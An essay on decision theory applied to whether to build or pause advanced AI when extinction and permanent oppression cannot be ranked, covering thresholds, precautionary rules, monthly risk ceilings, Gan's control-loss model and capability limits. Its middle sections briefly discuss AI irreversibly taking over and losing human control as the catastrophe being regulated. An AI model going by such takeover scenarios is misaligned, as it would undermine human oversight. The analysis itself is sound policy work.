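Whether two worst outcomes fall within a band or are on a par, neither is ranked above the other, and slightly improving one may not change that. But when they fall within a band, one may still be better and the rule ignores the difference, whereas when they are on a par, neither is better.

A fixed band and parity also allow different patterns of comparison. One of the conditions the encyclopedia gives for any ordering with a fixed band is that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then any fourth outcome D must be either worse than A or better than C. Suppose three extinctions come at different times, and each is better than the one before it by more than ε. The first and last then differ by more than 2ε, so permanent oppression can't be within ε of both. Parity doesn't have to meet this condition, so someone can judge that extinction in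 a thousand years is clearly better than extinction in ten years, which is clearly better than extinction now, and that all three are on a par with permanent oppression.

We could reproduce this pattern by ignoring only small differences when we compare extinctions with each other, and larger ones when we compare extinction with oppression. According to the encyclopedia, if the limit on ignored differences can depend on both items, it can represent any preferences without cycles among finitely many options. But the limits then only record which outcomes we can rank, and don't explain why we can't rank the others.

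A band also can't supply the missing comparison between extinction and permanent oppression, because it requires scores for both. But we can apply a band within each admissible ranking. In the earlier model, extinction scores −100 and oppression scores −100*w*. If building and pausing are the only options, a band of 5 makes building win at every weight from 0.95 up. Pausing still wins at lower weights, so both options remain acceptable.

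The 30 and the 20 settle the choice at every weight only if ε is at least 20, because the two catastrophes differ by that much when *w* is 0.8 or 1.2. Building then wins at every weight, and pausing would win at every weight if the 30 and the 20 were swapped. But anyone who defends a band this wide has to say that a difference one-fifth the size of extinction's score is too small to matter.

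## What changes if options only have to meet a threshold?

A threshold divides a scale in two and makes every difference between things on the same side irrelevant, however large, whereas a tolerance band makes only small differences irrelevant, wherever they fall on the scale. Someone choosing between building and pausing AI could set a threshold for how bad an outcome may be, or for how likely a catastrophe may be.

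### Treating all catastrophes alike

Martin Peterson has defined a catastrophe as any outcome that scores at or below some value *n* on a scale of how desirable a person or society finds it. H. Orri Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* compares this definition with several others.

We can turn the definition into a worst-case rule by treating all catastrophes as equally bad and otherwise applying leximin. Suppose *n* is −50. In the earlier model, extinction (E) scores −100 and permanent oppression (O) scores from −80 to −120, depending on the weight of lost freedom. Both are catastrophes at every weight, so they tie. The next-worst outcomes then decide the choice, and building wins because 30 exceeds 20.

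Someone who can't rank E and O can still reach this result by judging that each is bad enough to count. She doesn't need scores, because she can set the threshold at a particular outcome, such as the death of a billion people. The rule also avoids the cycles that tolerance bands produce, because if A and B are both catastrophes, and so are B and C, then A and C are too.

The drawback is that the rule ignores obvious differences. Safer build delays any extinction by ten years, but it loses to build because both could end in catastrophe and 30 exceeds 10. It would still lose if its worst outcome killed a billion people and spared the rest, as long as that counted as a catastrophe. E and O would tie even if one were a thousand times worse than the other. The rule ties them by disregarding the difference, so the tie is no evidence that they are equally bad.

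Tiny differences can still be decisive at the threshold. Stefánsson observes that an outcome that scores exactly *n* is a catastrophe, but with the slightest improvement it no longer is. If O scored exactly −50 and one prisoner then suffered for an hour less, building would be the only option that could end in catastrophe, so pausing would win.

The definition also depends on what we count as a single outcome. When 155 people died in a train accident at Kaprun in Austria, the regional governor called it a catastrophe. Few people would say the same of a year in which 552 people died on Austria's roads. Counted separately, none of those road accidents is bad enough to be a catastrophe, but it would be more natural to count the deaths together if they all resulted from one decision to raise the speed limit. Permanent oppression raises the same problem, because it consists of many arrests and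 punishments over centuries, and someone who counted them one by one might find no catastrophe under a pause.

The jurist Richard Posner defines a catastrophe as an event that does harm so great and sudden that it seems discontinuous with what came before. This definition would create a different problem, because a regime that grew more oppressive over fifty years might not be sudden enough to qualify, however terrible it became.

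### When both options have the same chance of catastrophe

If all catastrophes count alike, a natural way to compare options is by how likely each is to cause one. Peterson used this idea to make precise the precautionary principle, which is roughly that we should guard against very serious harm even when the science is uncertain. In one of Peterson's versions, we should reject an option if it is more likely than another to end in catastrophe, and if the two are equally likely to, both are acceptable.

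Peterson proved in 2006 that this rule conflicts with other plausible principles, and Stewart has shown that it conflicts with just one of them, called covariance. Covariance applies when an option is more likely to lead to a worse outcome than to a better one. If we swap the two outcomes so that the better one becomes more likely, only the new option should be acceptable in a choice between it and the original.

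Suppose there are ten equally likely states of the world. Let M be a catastrophe that kills a billion people, after which civilization recovers.

| States | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Good outcome | Good outcome |
| 6 to 8 | E | M |
| 9 and 10 | M | E |

The contradiction takes four steps:

1. Both options have a 50% chance of catastrophe, so the threshold rule accepts both.
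2. M is better than E, and the first option has a 30% chance of E and only a 20% chance of M.
3. Swapping E and M in the first option gives the second, which has a 20% chance of E and a 30% chance of M.
4. By covariance, only the second option is acceptable, which contradicts step 1.

Most people would agree with covariance here. The second option reduces the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, and its only downside is a higher chance of something much less bad.

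Peterson's original proof also assumed that the chooser can rank all the options. The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected that this excludes the cases where people most want a precautionary principle, because in those cases values are hard to compare and probabilities are unclear. Stewart's version drops that assumption and requires only that every choice includes some acceptable options, that we can compare the likelihoods of the events in the example, and that one of the two catastrophes is clearly preferable to the other.

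That last requirement matters when we compare extinction with oppression. Suppose we replace M with O in the table. If E and O are on a par, neither is clearly preferable, so covariance doesn't apply and the threshold rule can accept both options without contradiction. If the comparison is only vague, the rule conflicts with covariance at every weight except the one where E and O tie exactly. So the theorem allows us to treat these two catastrophes as tied, but not to treat all catastrophes that way.

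A defender of the rule could reply by giving up its second half. Stewart acknowledges that when two options are equally likely to end in catastrophe, a supporter of precaution might let other considerations decide. These could include how bad the catastrophes are, which would favor the second option. But severity would matter only when the chances were exactly equal. Given a choice between a 50% chance of extinction and a 51% chance of M, with a good outcome otherwise, the rule would still require us to risk extinction. Leximin's tie-breaker has a similar defect.

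Another reply is that the rule should apply only when the difference in likelihood is large and neither catastrophe is preferable to the other. Peterson proposed a similar rule, and Stewart has a second theorem about it. A defender could also insist that the severity of a catastrophe doesn't matter once it falls below the line. This avoids the contradiction, but only for someone who is indifferent between a billion people dying and everyone dying.

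### Many small risks and a vague line

The precautionary principle usually applies only when the risk of serious harm is high enough. Vredenburgh uses an argument from the philosopher Johanna Thoma to show why this threshold makes the principle hard to apply to AI. Each new AI system may add very little risk of extinction, so no single release seems to warrant precaution, even if all the releases together are very dangerous.

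Suppose a government bans anything with at least a 5% chance of causing extinction, and each AI release independently adds a 0.1% chance. Every release passes when the government considers it alone. But the combined risk is just over 5% after 52 releases and about 39% after 500.

The government could apply its limit to the running total instead. With an exact limit of 5%, it would stop before the 52nd release. But suppose the law prohibits only a "serious" risk of extinction. The total rises from 4.97% after 51 releases to 5.07% after 52. That increase seems too small to turn an acceptable risk into a serious one, and so does the increase from every other release, as in a sorites argument.

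Vredenburgh adds that the precautionary principle doesn't specify how many decisions to consider together. If politicians consider one release at a time, the principle will probably favor going ahead, because the benefits are significant and the added risk is tiny. If they consider the whole series, it will probably favor caution. She expects them to take a short-term view, as they have with climate change.

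Adding up the risk of each release may also miss how the danger grows. Vredenburgh draws on Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as a deliberate nuclear war, and accumulative risks, which gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse. She compares accumulative risks to banks keeping less and less cash in reserve. For years, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the financial system could absorb shocks and nothing went wrong that would have prompted stricter rules. If AI makes institutions fragile in this way, a regulator would learn little by examining one release at a time. It would do better to test how the whole system responds to shocks, as central banks now do.

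The same difficulty arises when officials ignore risks they consider negligible. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) gives the example of a regulator who approves many chemicals because each poses a negligible risk, although their combined risk is not negligible. The paper also proves, more generally, that a precautionary rule violates a condition called Sub-alternative Dominance if it allows some trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary benefits but ignores catastrophic risks below a threshold. This condition requires the overall ranking of options to reflect how they rank in each separate respect.

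Suppose the threshold is 1% and two useful chemicals each pose a 0.6% risk of catastrophe. If a regulator considers them separately, approving each one is better than banning it. But approving both creates a risk of about 1.2%, which is above the threshold, so banning both may be better. To apply such a rule consistently, the regulator would have to assess all the policies it will ever consider at once, which Stefánsson points out is impossible. Stefánsson also proves that a rule that ignores small *differences* in risk violates transitivity, much as epsilon-maximin does.

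Regulators can partly get around this by setting an exact limit on total risk and dividing it among the decisions they expect to make. If they expect 100 AI releases and the total limit is 5%, they could allow each release a risk of about 0.05%. The exact figures would be somewhat arbitrary, but so are speed limits, and drivers still benefit from having a number instead of "too fast". A limit is easier to defend than a stipulation that extinction is worse than oppression, because a limit can be useful without being the uniquely correct one.

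### Good enough in many possible futures

A limit on risk is a form of satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Someone who requires the risk of catastrophe to be below 10% treats a policy with a 1% risk and a policy with a 9% risk as equally acceptable.

This is harder to apply when nobody knows the probabilities. Robust satisficing looks for an option that is good enough across a wide range of plausible futures. Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad assess it as a norm for long-term policy in *Tough Enough?* (2022). Suppose the risk of catastrophe depends on how well safety research goes:

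| Policy | Research goes well | Research goes moderately well | Research goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 4% | 30% |
| B | 6% | 7% | 9% |
| C | 8% | 8% | 8% |

With a limit of 10%, all three policies are good enough if we consider only the middle column. Robust satisficing rejects A, because its risk is 30% if research goes badly, and accepts both B and C. Maximin across the three columns selects C, whose highest risk is 8%.

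One objection is that B seems better than C, since it is safer in two of the three futures and only slightly riskier in the other, yet robust satisficing gives no reason to prefer B. The best reply is probably that our estimates are too unreliable for the difference between 7% and 8% to mean much. That reply doesn't help when acceptable policies differ by a lot. A strict version of the rule also doesn't settle the choice when every policy exceeds the limit in some future.

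### A ceiling of 1% a month

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, suggests ways for the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI. The group, which forecasts AI progress, considers a risk ceiling ideal but difficult to carry out. Its example is a limit of 1% existential risk per month for each company. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates.

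The group based this figure on the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. As an example, it supposed this would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that AI would irreversibly take over. It estimated that the United States could use assessors and a ceiling to reduce the risk to about 40% and still stay ahead of China. If we spread 40% evenly over 18 months and three companies, each company gets just under 1% a month.

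So the group based the ceiling on what it thinks one country could achieve, not on a level of risk that anyone would normally call good enough. The group points out that US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the harm would be far greater than that of a plane crash.

A monthly ceiling also lets risk accumulate. If one company took a 1% risk every month for ten years, the total risk would be about 70%. A 1% ceiling can even rule out the safer of two policies. It would allow a policy with a 1% risk in each of 30 months, for a total of 26%, but forbid one with a 2% risk in one month and 0.1% in each of the other 29, for a total of less than 5%.

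The assessors would need a definition of catastrophe too. The AI Futures Project mentions the death of more than a billion people as one possible marker of an AI takeover, but governments might have lost the power to intervene long before then. An earlier marker would be when a company's chief executive can no longer turn off its data center. The group prefers early markers, although it admits that they are still somewhat vague and may be harder to agree on. It also worries that companies would pressure the assessors, or that a government could use a subjective risk estimate to punish a company it disliked.

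### Can a ceiling and a deadline both hold?

The economist Li Gan has built a model to find out how much such a ceiling would cost. In Gan's model, a lab divides its computing power among making its AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. Its hazard, or rate of risk per month, is

(*h* + *kv*) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the danger of running the current model, *v* is the speed at which capability increases, *k* is the danger per unit of increase, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. Pausing development makes *v* zero, but the danger of running the current model remains.

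Gan asks whether a regulator can make two promises at once. The first is a ceiling of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. This deadline represents the lead over a rival country.

A policy can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the lab has to halve it nearly six times. On Gan's central assumption, each halving takes 2.9 months even if all the lab's computing power goes to safety research, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, 18 for development at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. If research were less than about 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take longer than 30 months and no policy could keep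 both promises.

Gan then describes a policy that does keep them. For the first year, the lab uses all its computing power for safety research, then follows the full-speed path of development exactly one year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the lab needs only an eighth of it for capability research instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. The policy works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. Between 0.57 and 0.69, the model doesn't show whether any policy would work.

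At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, while developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk at the assumed productivity. Under the policy, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. All of that loss comes early, since they get no services for the first 30 months.

The policy is an example of robust satisficing, because it stays within both limits at every level of productivity that the regulator can't rule out. But the numbers depend on judgment, since nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the 75% risk, the 18 months and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's example, and derives the productivity of safety research from the group's guess that regulation could reduce the risk to 40%. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the danger are much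 lower, at 5% to 10%. Starting from a lower estimate wouldn't change the 0.57 and the 0.69, because Gan would then lower the ceiling in proportion.

### Policies that a ceiling leaves unranked

Several policies in Gan's model start with a phase devoted entirely to safety research and then repeat the full-speed path. They differ in how long that phase lasts and how much computing power goes to safety afterward. The table gives their results at the assumed productivity.

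| Policy | Within the ceiling? | Risk of catastrophe | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | No | 75% | None |
| 12 months of safety research, then the usual 5% of computing power for safety | No | 9% | 4.7% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then about 40% for safety | Yes | 8% | 4.1% |
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare computing power for safety | Yes | 2% | 13% |

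The last two policies both meet the ceiling and the deadline, so a regulator who cares only about meeting them has no reason to prefer one over the other, even though one is four times as likely to end in catastrophe. Yet the ceiling rules out the policy with a 9% risk but not the one with an 8% risk, because the first exceeds the monthly limit near the end of development.

The regulator could add a second step and choose the acceptable policy that keeps the most services for customers, which is the one with an 8% risk. Or it could choose the acceptable policy with the lowest risk, which gives up about nine percentage points more of five-year services to reduce the chance of catastrophe by six points. Gan reports risk and services separately and doesn't convert one into the other. Many people would think the lower risk well worth the lost services, but they would be relying on a comparison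 that the ceiling was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Limits on capability

A risk ceiling depends on estimates that experts may dispute every month, whereas a capability limit uses a proxy for risk that is easier to measure. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed capability limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and would let developers pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient.

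The writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too strong, since a developer without adequate safeguards would have to stop. But the proposal depends heavily on who decides what is "sufficient". Participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which drew on 166 experts, generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

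OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Perplexity is also easy to game, and capping it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning.

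*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Vladimir Ivanov, gives some evidence of how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among downloadable models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capability rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models. If the same were true of the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

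### One ceiling for two catastrophes

Gan's ceiling covers only the loss of human control over AI. A pause that greatly increased the chance of a permanent human dictatorship could stay within it. To take account of both extinction and oppression, a regulator needs either one ceiling on their combined probability or a separate ceiling for each.

Suppose building has a 10% chance of E and a 2% chance of O, while pausing has a 2% chance of E and a 10% chance of O. The combined risk is 12% either way. A 15% ceiling on the combined risk permits both options, and a 10% ceiling permits neither. Adding the probabilities treats E and O as equally bad, so it can't distinguish the options even for someone certain that one catastrophe is much worse.

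Separate ceilings can distinguish building from pausing. If the ceiling is 12% for E and 5% for O, only building is acceptable, and if the ceilings are swapped, only pausing is. In this example, the only way to reduce the risk of one catastrophe is to accept more risk of the other, so anyone who sets different ceilings needs a reason to tolerate more risk of one than of the other. The obvious reason would be that one is worse. Where the risks don't trade off this way, O might have a stricter ceiling just because oppression is easier to prevent.

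## What can decide between building and pausing when the worst outcomes do not?

Someone who can't rank extinction (E) against permanent oppression (O) still has to build or pause. She could consider how likely each catastrophe is and how good the other outcomes are, or use a tie-breaker such as a coin toss. But she might first ask whether she can justify either choice.

### Is either choice justified?

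Suppose for now that only the worst outcomes matter, so that building and pausing compare exactly as E and O do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three views of what justifies a choice. Optimization requires an option to be at least as good as every alternative. Maximization, a weaker standard defended by Amartya Sen, requires only that no alternative is better. Chang's comparativism requires a positive relation of value between the options, and it counts parity as such a relation.

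| View | If E and O are on a par | If E and O are incomparable |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization | Neither choice is justified | Neither choice is justified |
| Maximization | Either choice is justified | Either choice is justified |
| Comparativism | Either choice is justified | Neither choice is justified |

A government can't respond to optimization by refusing to choose, because it will either allow companies to build advanced AI or stop them. Joseph Raz thought people in this position can still act rationally, because if there are good reasons for each of two incommensurable options, choosing either one for those reasons is justified. Chang disagrees when the options are incomparable, because she thinks what makes a choice correct is how the options compare.

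Comparativism therefore relies heavily on a distinction that is very hard to draw. Parity and limited incomparability fit the same judgments about which catastrophes are worse, yet on Chang's view a government could justify its choice if the catastrophes were on a par but not if they were incomparable. Maximization avoids this difficulty but does not help the government choose.

### Can precaution allow trade-offs?

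One way to get more help is to choose the option less likely to end in catastrophe. Stewart's second theorem concerns a cautious version of this rule, which forbids the riskier of two options when:

- each option has exactly one catastrophic outcome, and neither catastrophe is preferable to the other
- neither catastrophe is so unlikely that we can ignore it
- the riskier option is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe.

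If E and O are on a par, this rule can choose between building and pausing where leximin can't. But Stewart proves that the rule conflicts with allowing even one trade-off between the risk of catastrophe and other benefits. Suppose a difference of five percentage points is enough, and two plans have the same possible outcomes.

| Plan | Extinction | Life much as now | Long, healthy lives for everyone |
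|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Second | 16% | 4% | 80% |

The rule forbids the second plan. Anyone who finds that plan acceptable, or who would accept a similar trade-off anywhere else, has to reject the rule.

The proof is very short, and the theorem is interesting mainly because it assumes so little. Like Stewart's theorem about covariance, it doesn't require that all options can be ranked. The rule's defenders could deny that any such trade-off is acceptable, but Stefánsson notes that most of them accept some trade-offs to avoid the charge of absolutism. They could permit the second plan by requiring a difference of ten points instead of five, but they would then have to reject every trade-off involving a difference of ten points or more.

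Stewart suggests that the conflict may come from weighing trade-offs and taking precautions at the same time. We could do one first and use the other only to choose among the options that remain.

### Trade-offs first

The philosopher Isaac Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, argues that a rational person may treat several probabilities as permissible to use, without believing that one of them is correct. A two-step rule associated with Levi works as follows:

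1. Keep every option that has the highest expected utility on at least one admissible probability.
2. Of those, choose the option whose lowest expected utility, across all the admissible probabilities, is highest.

Suppose success is worth 100 if we build and 40 if we pause, and catastrophe is worth −100 either way. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if we pause, but for building, one estimate is 10% and another is 60%.

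| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Build, on the low estimate | 10% | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 |
| Build, on the high estimate | 60% | 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20 |
| Pause | 10% | 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 100 = 26 |

Both options pass the first step because building is best on the low estimate and pausing is best on the high one. The second step selects pausing because its score of 26 is higher than building's −20. Leximin would select building on the same scores, since the worst outcomes tie at −100 and building's next-worst outcome, at 100, is better than pausing's, at 40.

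The result would reverse if every admissible estimate of *p*, the chance that building ends in catastrophe, were below 37%. Building's expected utility is 100 − 200*p*, which is higher than 26 when *p* is below 37%, so building would then win at the first step. If some estimates are below 37% and others are above it, both options survive and pausing wins the second step. Anyone who wants to build therefore has to rule out every estimate above 37%, which would be hard at present because the estimates that Gan cites range from 5% to 75%.

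The result can also change if the risk of pausing is uncertain. Suppose it could be 10% or 50%, whatever the risk of building. At 50%, pausing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 100 = −30. Both options still pass the first step, but the second step now favors building because −20 is higher than −30. This happens only if the risk of pausing is above about 43% on some admissible estimate.

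So far we have assumed that E and O tie by giving them the same score. Levi's approach also allows several admissible utilities. If E scores −100 and O scores from −80 to −120, as in the earlier model, a pause with a 10% risk of O has an expected utility between 24 and 28. The dispute about which catastrophe is worse changes the expected utility of pausing by only four points, while the dispute about the probability of extinction changes that of building by 100. Pausing would lose at the second step only if O might be more than 5.6 times as bad as E.

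The comparison between E and O matters much more if we know nothing about the probabilities. Stewart points out that the second step is equivalent to maximin when every probability is admissible. With several admissible utilities, the result can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we fix E at −100, O could score as low as −120, so maximin favors building. If we instead fix O at −100 and keep the same relative weights, E could score as low as −125, so maximin favors pausing.

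### What happens to a compromise?

Sen's maximization would be a more permissive first step. It keeps any option that no single rival beats on every admissible probability. In an example from *a note against the maximality rule*, an agent thinks the probability that an AI pause reduces existential risk is anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65. If a pause that backfired would do as much harm as a successful one would do good, pausing would be better if the probability were above 0.5 and worse if it were below. Maximization would therefore permit both pausing and not pausing.

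Levi's first step gives the same answer when there are only two options, but the two approaches can differ when there are three. Levi shows this with a pair of bets on which of two hypotheses is true.

| Option | First hypothesis is true | Second hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | 55 | −45 |
| Second bet | −45 | 55 |
| No bet | 0 | 0 |

Suppose every probability is admissible. Whatever the probability, the expected utilities of the two bets average 5, so at least one of them is better than not betting. Levi therefore rules out not betting. Maximization permits it because neither bet beats it on *every* probability.

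Now suppose each bet pays 45 or −55. The average is −5, so not betting is best when the hypotheses are about equally likely. Levi's rule now permits all three options. Maximization permits all three in both cases, and Levi considers its failure to distinguish the cases a serious defect.

This difference matters for a compromise between building and pausing. *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (Levi 2006) imagines two leaders, George and Tony, who must decide together what to do about the Iraq War. They agree about how good each outcome would be but disagree about the probabilities. George wants to stay and Tony wants to leave at once, but both rank a phased withdrawal second. Levi thinks they should treat both sets of probabilities as admissible, along with every weighted average of the two.

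Two governments could disagree about AI in the same way. Suppose building scores 100 and pausing 0 on one government's probabilities, and the scores are reversed on the other's. A partial pause that scores 45 on both is never best, because on any weighted average either building or pausing scores at least 50. If the partial pause scores 55 on both, it is best when the two sets of probabilities get equal weight. Considering every weighted average therefore keeps a good enough compromise available, whereas choosing by rankings alone would rule it out because neither government ranks it first. Levi acknowledges that other theorists, including Teddy Seidenfeld, reject the requirement to admit every average. Without that requirement, even a very good compromise might be ruled out.

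The two-step rule violates property α, as Levi's bets show. When all three original options are available, both bets survive the first step and tie at the second, because each has a lowest expected utility of −45. If we remove the second bet, not betting survives the first step and wins the second, because its lowest expected utility is 0. The first bet therefore goes from acceptable to unacceptable just because another option was removed.

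### Catastrophe first

*Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?* (Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne, 2023) describes a model by the philosophers Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel that puts precaution first. Each outcome gets two scores. The first is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, and the second is the outcome's ordinary utility. We choose the option with the higher expected first score, and use the second score only to break ties.

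If building and pausing both have a 10% risk, their first scores tie at −0.1, and building wins on ordinary utility. If building has a 60% risk, its first score is −0.6 and pausing wins. The break-even risk for building is therefore 10%, compared with 37% under expected utility. At 10.001%, pausing wins even if building successfully has a utility of a million.

This model has some advantages over maximin, because it accounts for how likely a catastrophe is and gives the same answers as ordinary expected utility when no outcome is catastrophic. It also doesn't need a separate precautionary principle. It gives up the standard axiom of continuity, which implies that for any three outcomes ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. But someone who thinks no ordinary benefit could justify any additional risk of extinction already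 rejects that axiom, and for her the model follows from what she values.

Stewart thinks the choice between the two orders may depend on the views people already hold. Supporters of expected utility may find precaution easier to accept if it comes second, while strong supporters of precaution won't want to subordinate it to trade-offs. Other people may object to any strict order, because a vast improvement in safety seems worth some loss of expected utility, and a vast gain in expected utility seems worth some loss of safety.

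In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the philosopher Martin Smith discusses the difficulties of giving one value absolute priority over another. Suppose we give a patient's death an infinitely negative score, and a doctor has to choose among three medicines whose chances of killing the patient are 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. All three have an infinitely negative expected utility, so they tie, although the doctor should obviously choose the third. Bartha and his colleagues avoid this problem because their first score is finite.

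Their model still allows tiny risks to outweigh everything else. Chad Lee-Stronach has proposed ignoring risks that are small enough, and Smith would decide which risks to ignore by how abnormal the outcome would be, not how improbable. Neither proposal helps when building has a risk of 10.001% and pausing has a risk of 10%, because both risks are far too large to ignore and only the difference between them is small. Ignoring small differences would bring back the violations of transitivity that Stefánsson identified.

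We also have to decide whether E and O belong on the same level. In the earlier example, building is more likely to end in E, pausing is more likely to end in O, and the combined risks are equal. If E and O are on the same level, the choice depends on ordinary utility. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne extend the model so that people can rank kinds of catastrophe on separate levels. Pausing wins if E is on the top level, and building wins if O is. Someone who considers E and O on a par has no reason to put either on top, but putting them on the same level treats them as equally bad.

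Steel and Bartha's *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle* (2023) applies the model to dividing resources among several catastrophic risks, and argues that the model can support balancing disaster prevention against other concerns. This may be more useful to a government that can spend money on reducing both risks than to one that must either build or pause.

### A coin toss, the status quo or waiting

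If E and O are on a par, maximization and comparativism both permit either choice, so neither gives a reason to object if a government decides by tossing a coin. But if one catastrophe is worse and the government doesn't know which, a coin toss might select the wrong option when further research could have identified the right one.

A coin toss can also protect against uncertainty about probabilities. Tossing a coin between Levi's original two bets has an expected utility of 5 whatever the probabilities are, while either bet alone could have an expected utility as low as −45. Someone who wants to maximize the lowest expected utility should therefore toss the coin. But once the coin selects the first bet, her lowest expected utility is −45 again, so by the same reasoning she should toss it again. She can benefit from the coin only if she binds herself to accept the result. On the original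 figures, tossing a coin between building and pausing doesn't provide even this protection, because its expected utility on the high estimate is 3, halfway between −20 and 26, while pausing guarantees 26.

Keeping to the status quo seems less arbitrary than tossing a coin, and Stewart notes that some decision theorists assume a status quo option is always available. With AI, it is unclear whether that option is building or pausing. Companies are already developing more advanced systems, so building would continue what they are doing, while pausing would keep AI at its present level. People who agree to favor the status quo could therefore still disagree about what to do.

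A better reason to favor a pause is that it may keep more options open. A government that pauses can build later, but nobody can reverse extinction. Suppose a few years of research would reveal whether building has a 10% or a 60% risk, and the delay would reduce the expected utility of building by 10. If the risk turns out to be 10%, the government builds and gets an expected utility of 70. If it is 60%, the government continues the pause and gets 26. A permanent pause gets 26 in both cases, so waiting for the research is never worse than pausing permanently, and it is much better if the risk is 10%. Building immediately has a higher expected utility than waiting only if the government is more than 82% confident that the risk is 10%.

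This calculation assumes that the research succeeds, that waiting adds no danger and that the government can end the pause. The last assumption is doubtful given what happened to Germany's nuclear moratorium. A pause that led to permanent oppression would also close off other options as completely as extinction would. What the government can expect to learn also depends on why it can't rank E and O. If they are on a par, research may reveal how likely each catastrophe is, but it won't reveal which is worse.

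### Can a government commit on behalf of others?

Andersson and Herlitz see incommensurability as both a problem and an opportunity. When the usual considerations don't settle a choice, people can use other criteria, such as which option best fits their previous choices. Sartre's student, for example, could decide what sort of person to be.

Chang develops a similar idea by distinguishing two kinds of reasons. Given reasons come from facts about the options, such as the salary of a legal career. People create will-based reasons by committing themselves to an option. If law and music are on a par, someone can commit to music and so give herself a reason to stay with it when another chance to study law comes along. Will-based reasons have this role only when given reasons can't guide the choice, so they couldn't justify a career that was clearly worse.

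This seems less able to justify a government's choice between building and pausing. The musician commits her own life, while a government that commits to building exposes everyone to the risk of extinction. If Rabinowicz is right about parity, one citizen could permissibly prefer the risk of oppression and another the risk of extinction. An official's commitment to one of these preferences doesn't seem to give either citizen a new reason to share it.

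Governments bind their citizens through treaties and constitutions, but their authority to do so depends on fair procedures and on other people's reliance on their promises, which are given reasons in Chang's sense. A vote could supply such a reason. But a vote in one country would leave out most of the people whom extinction would kill, so Haggstrom's demand for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population is more appropriate here than a national mandate. Even a worldwide vote would leave out future generations.

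### Switching back and forth

Commitment is also one answer to the worry that a series of permissible choices can leave someone worse off. For example, a government might give up a safer way of building for a pause, then give up the pause for a riskier way of building. Maximization permits both changes if each new option is on a par with the one it replaces.

One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that constantly switching between options defeats their purpose. A career in music usually succeeds only if the musician sticks with it. Similarly, a pause that governments abandon every two years may add little safety while still delaying the benefits of AI.

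In a 2000 paper, Broome argued that choosing law over music is also a decision against any less successful career in music. Someone who is later offered such a career should therefore stay in law, unless she repudiates her earlier choice. Broome saw nothing irrational in repudiating it and switching, even though she ends up worse off than she could have been. But he found it puzzling that someone would endorse both decisions at once.

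Broome's reply works less well for governments, because a newly elected government often repudiates its predecessor's decisions. Each government could act rationally by this standard while repeated changes of policy left the country worse off. Chang's will-based reasons may not prevent this either, since the new government never made the old commitment.

A treaty could discourage switching by imposing a penalty on any country that leaves. But if building and pausing are on a par, a small penalty might not make leaving worse than staying, for the same reason that an extra hour of life doesn't settle how extinction compares with oppression. The penalty would have to be large enough that leaving and staying are no longer on a par.
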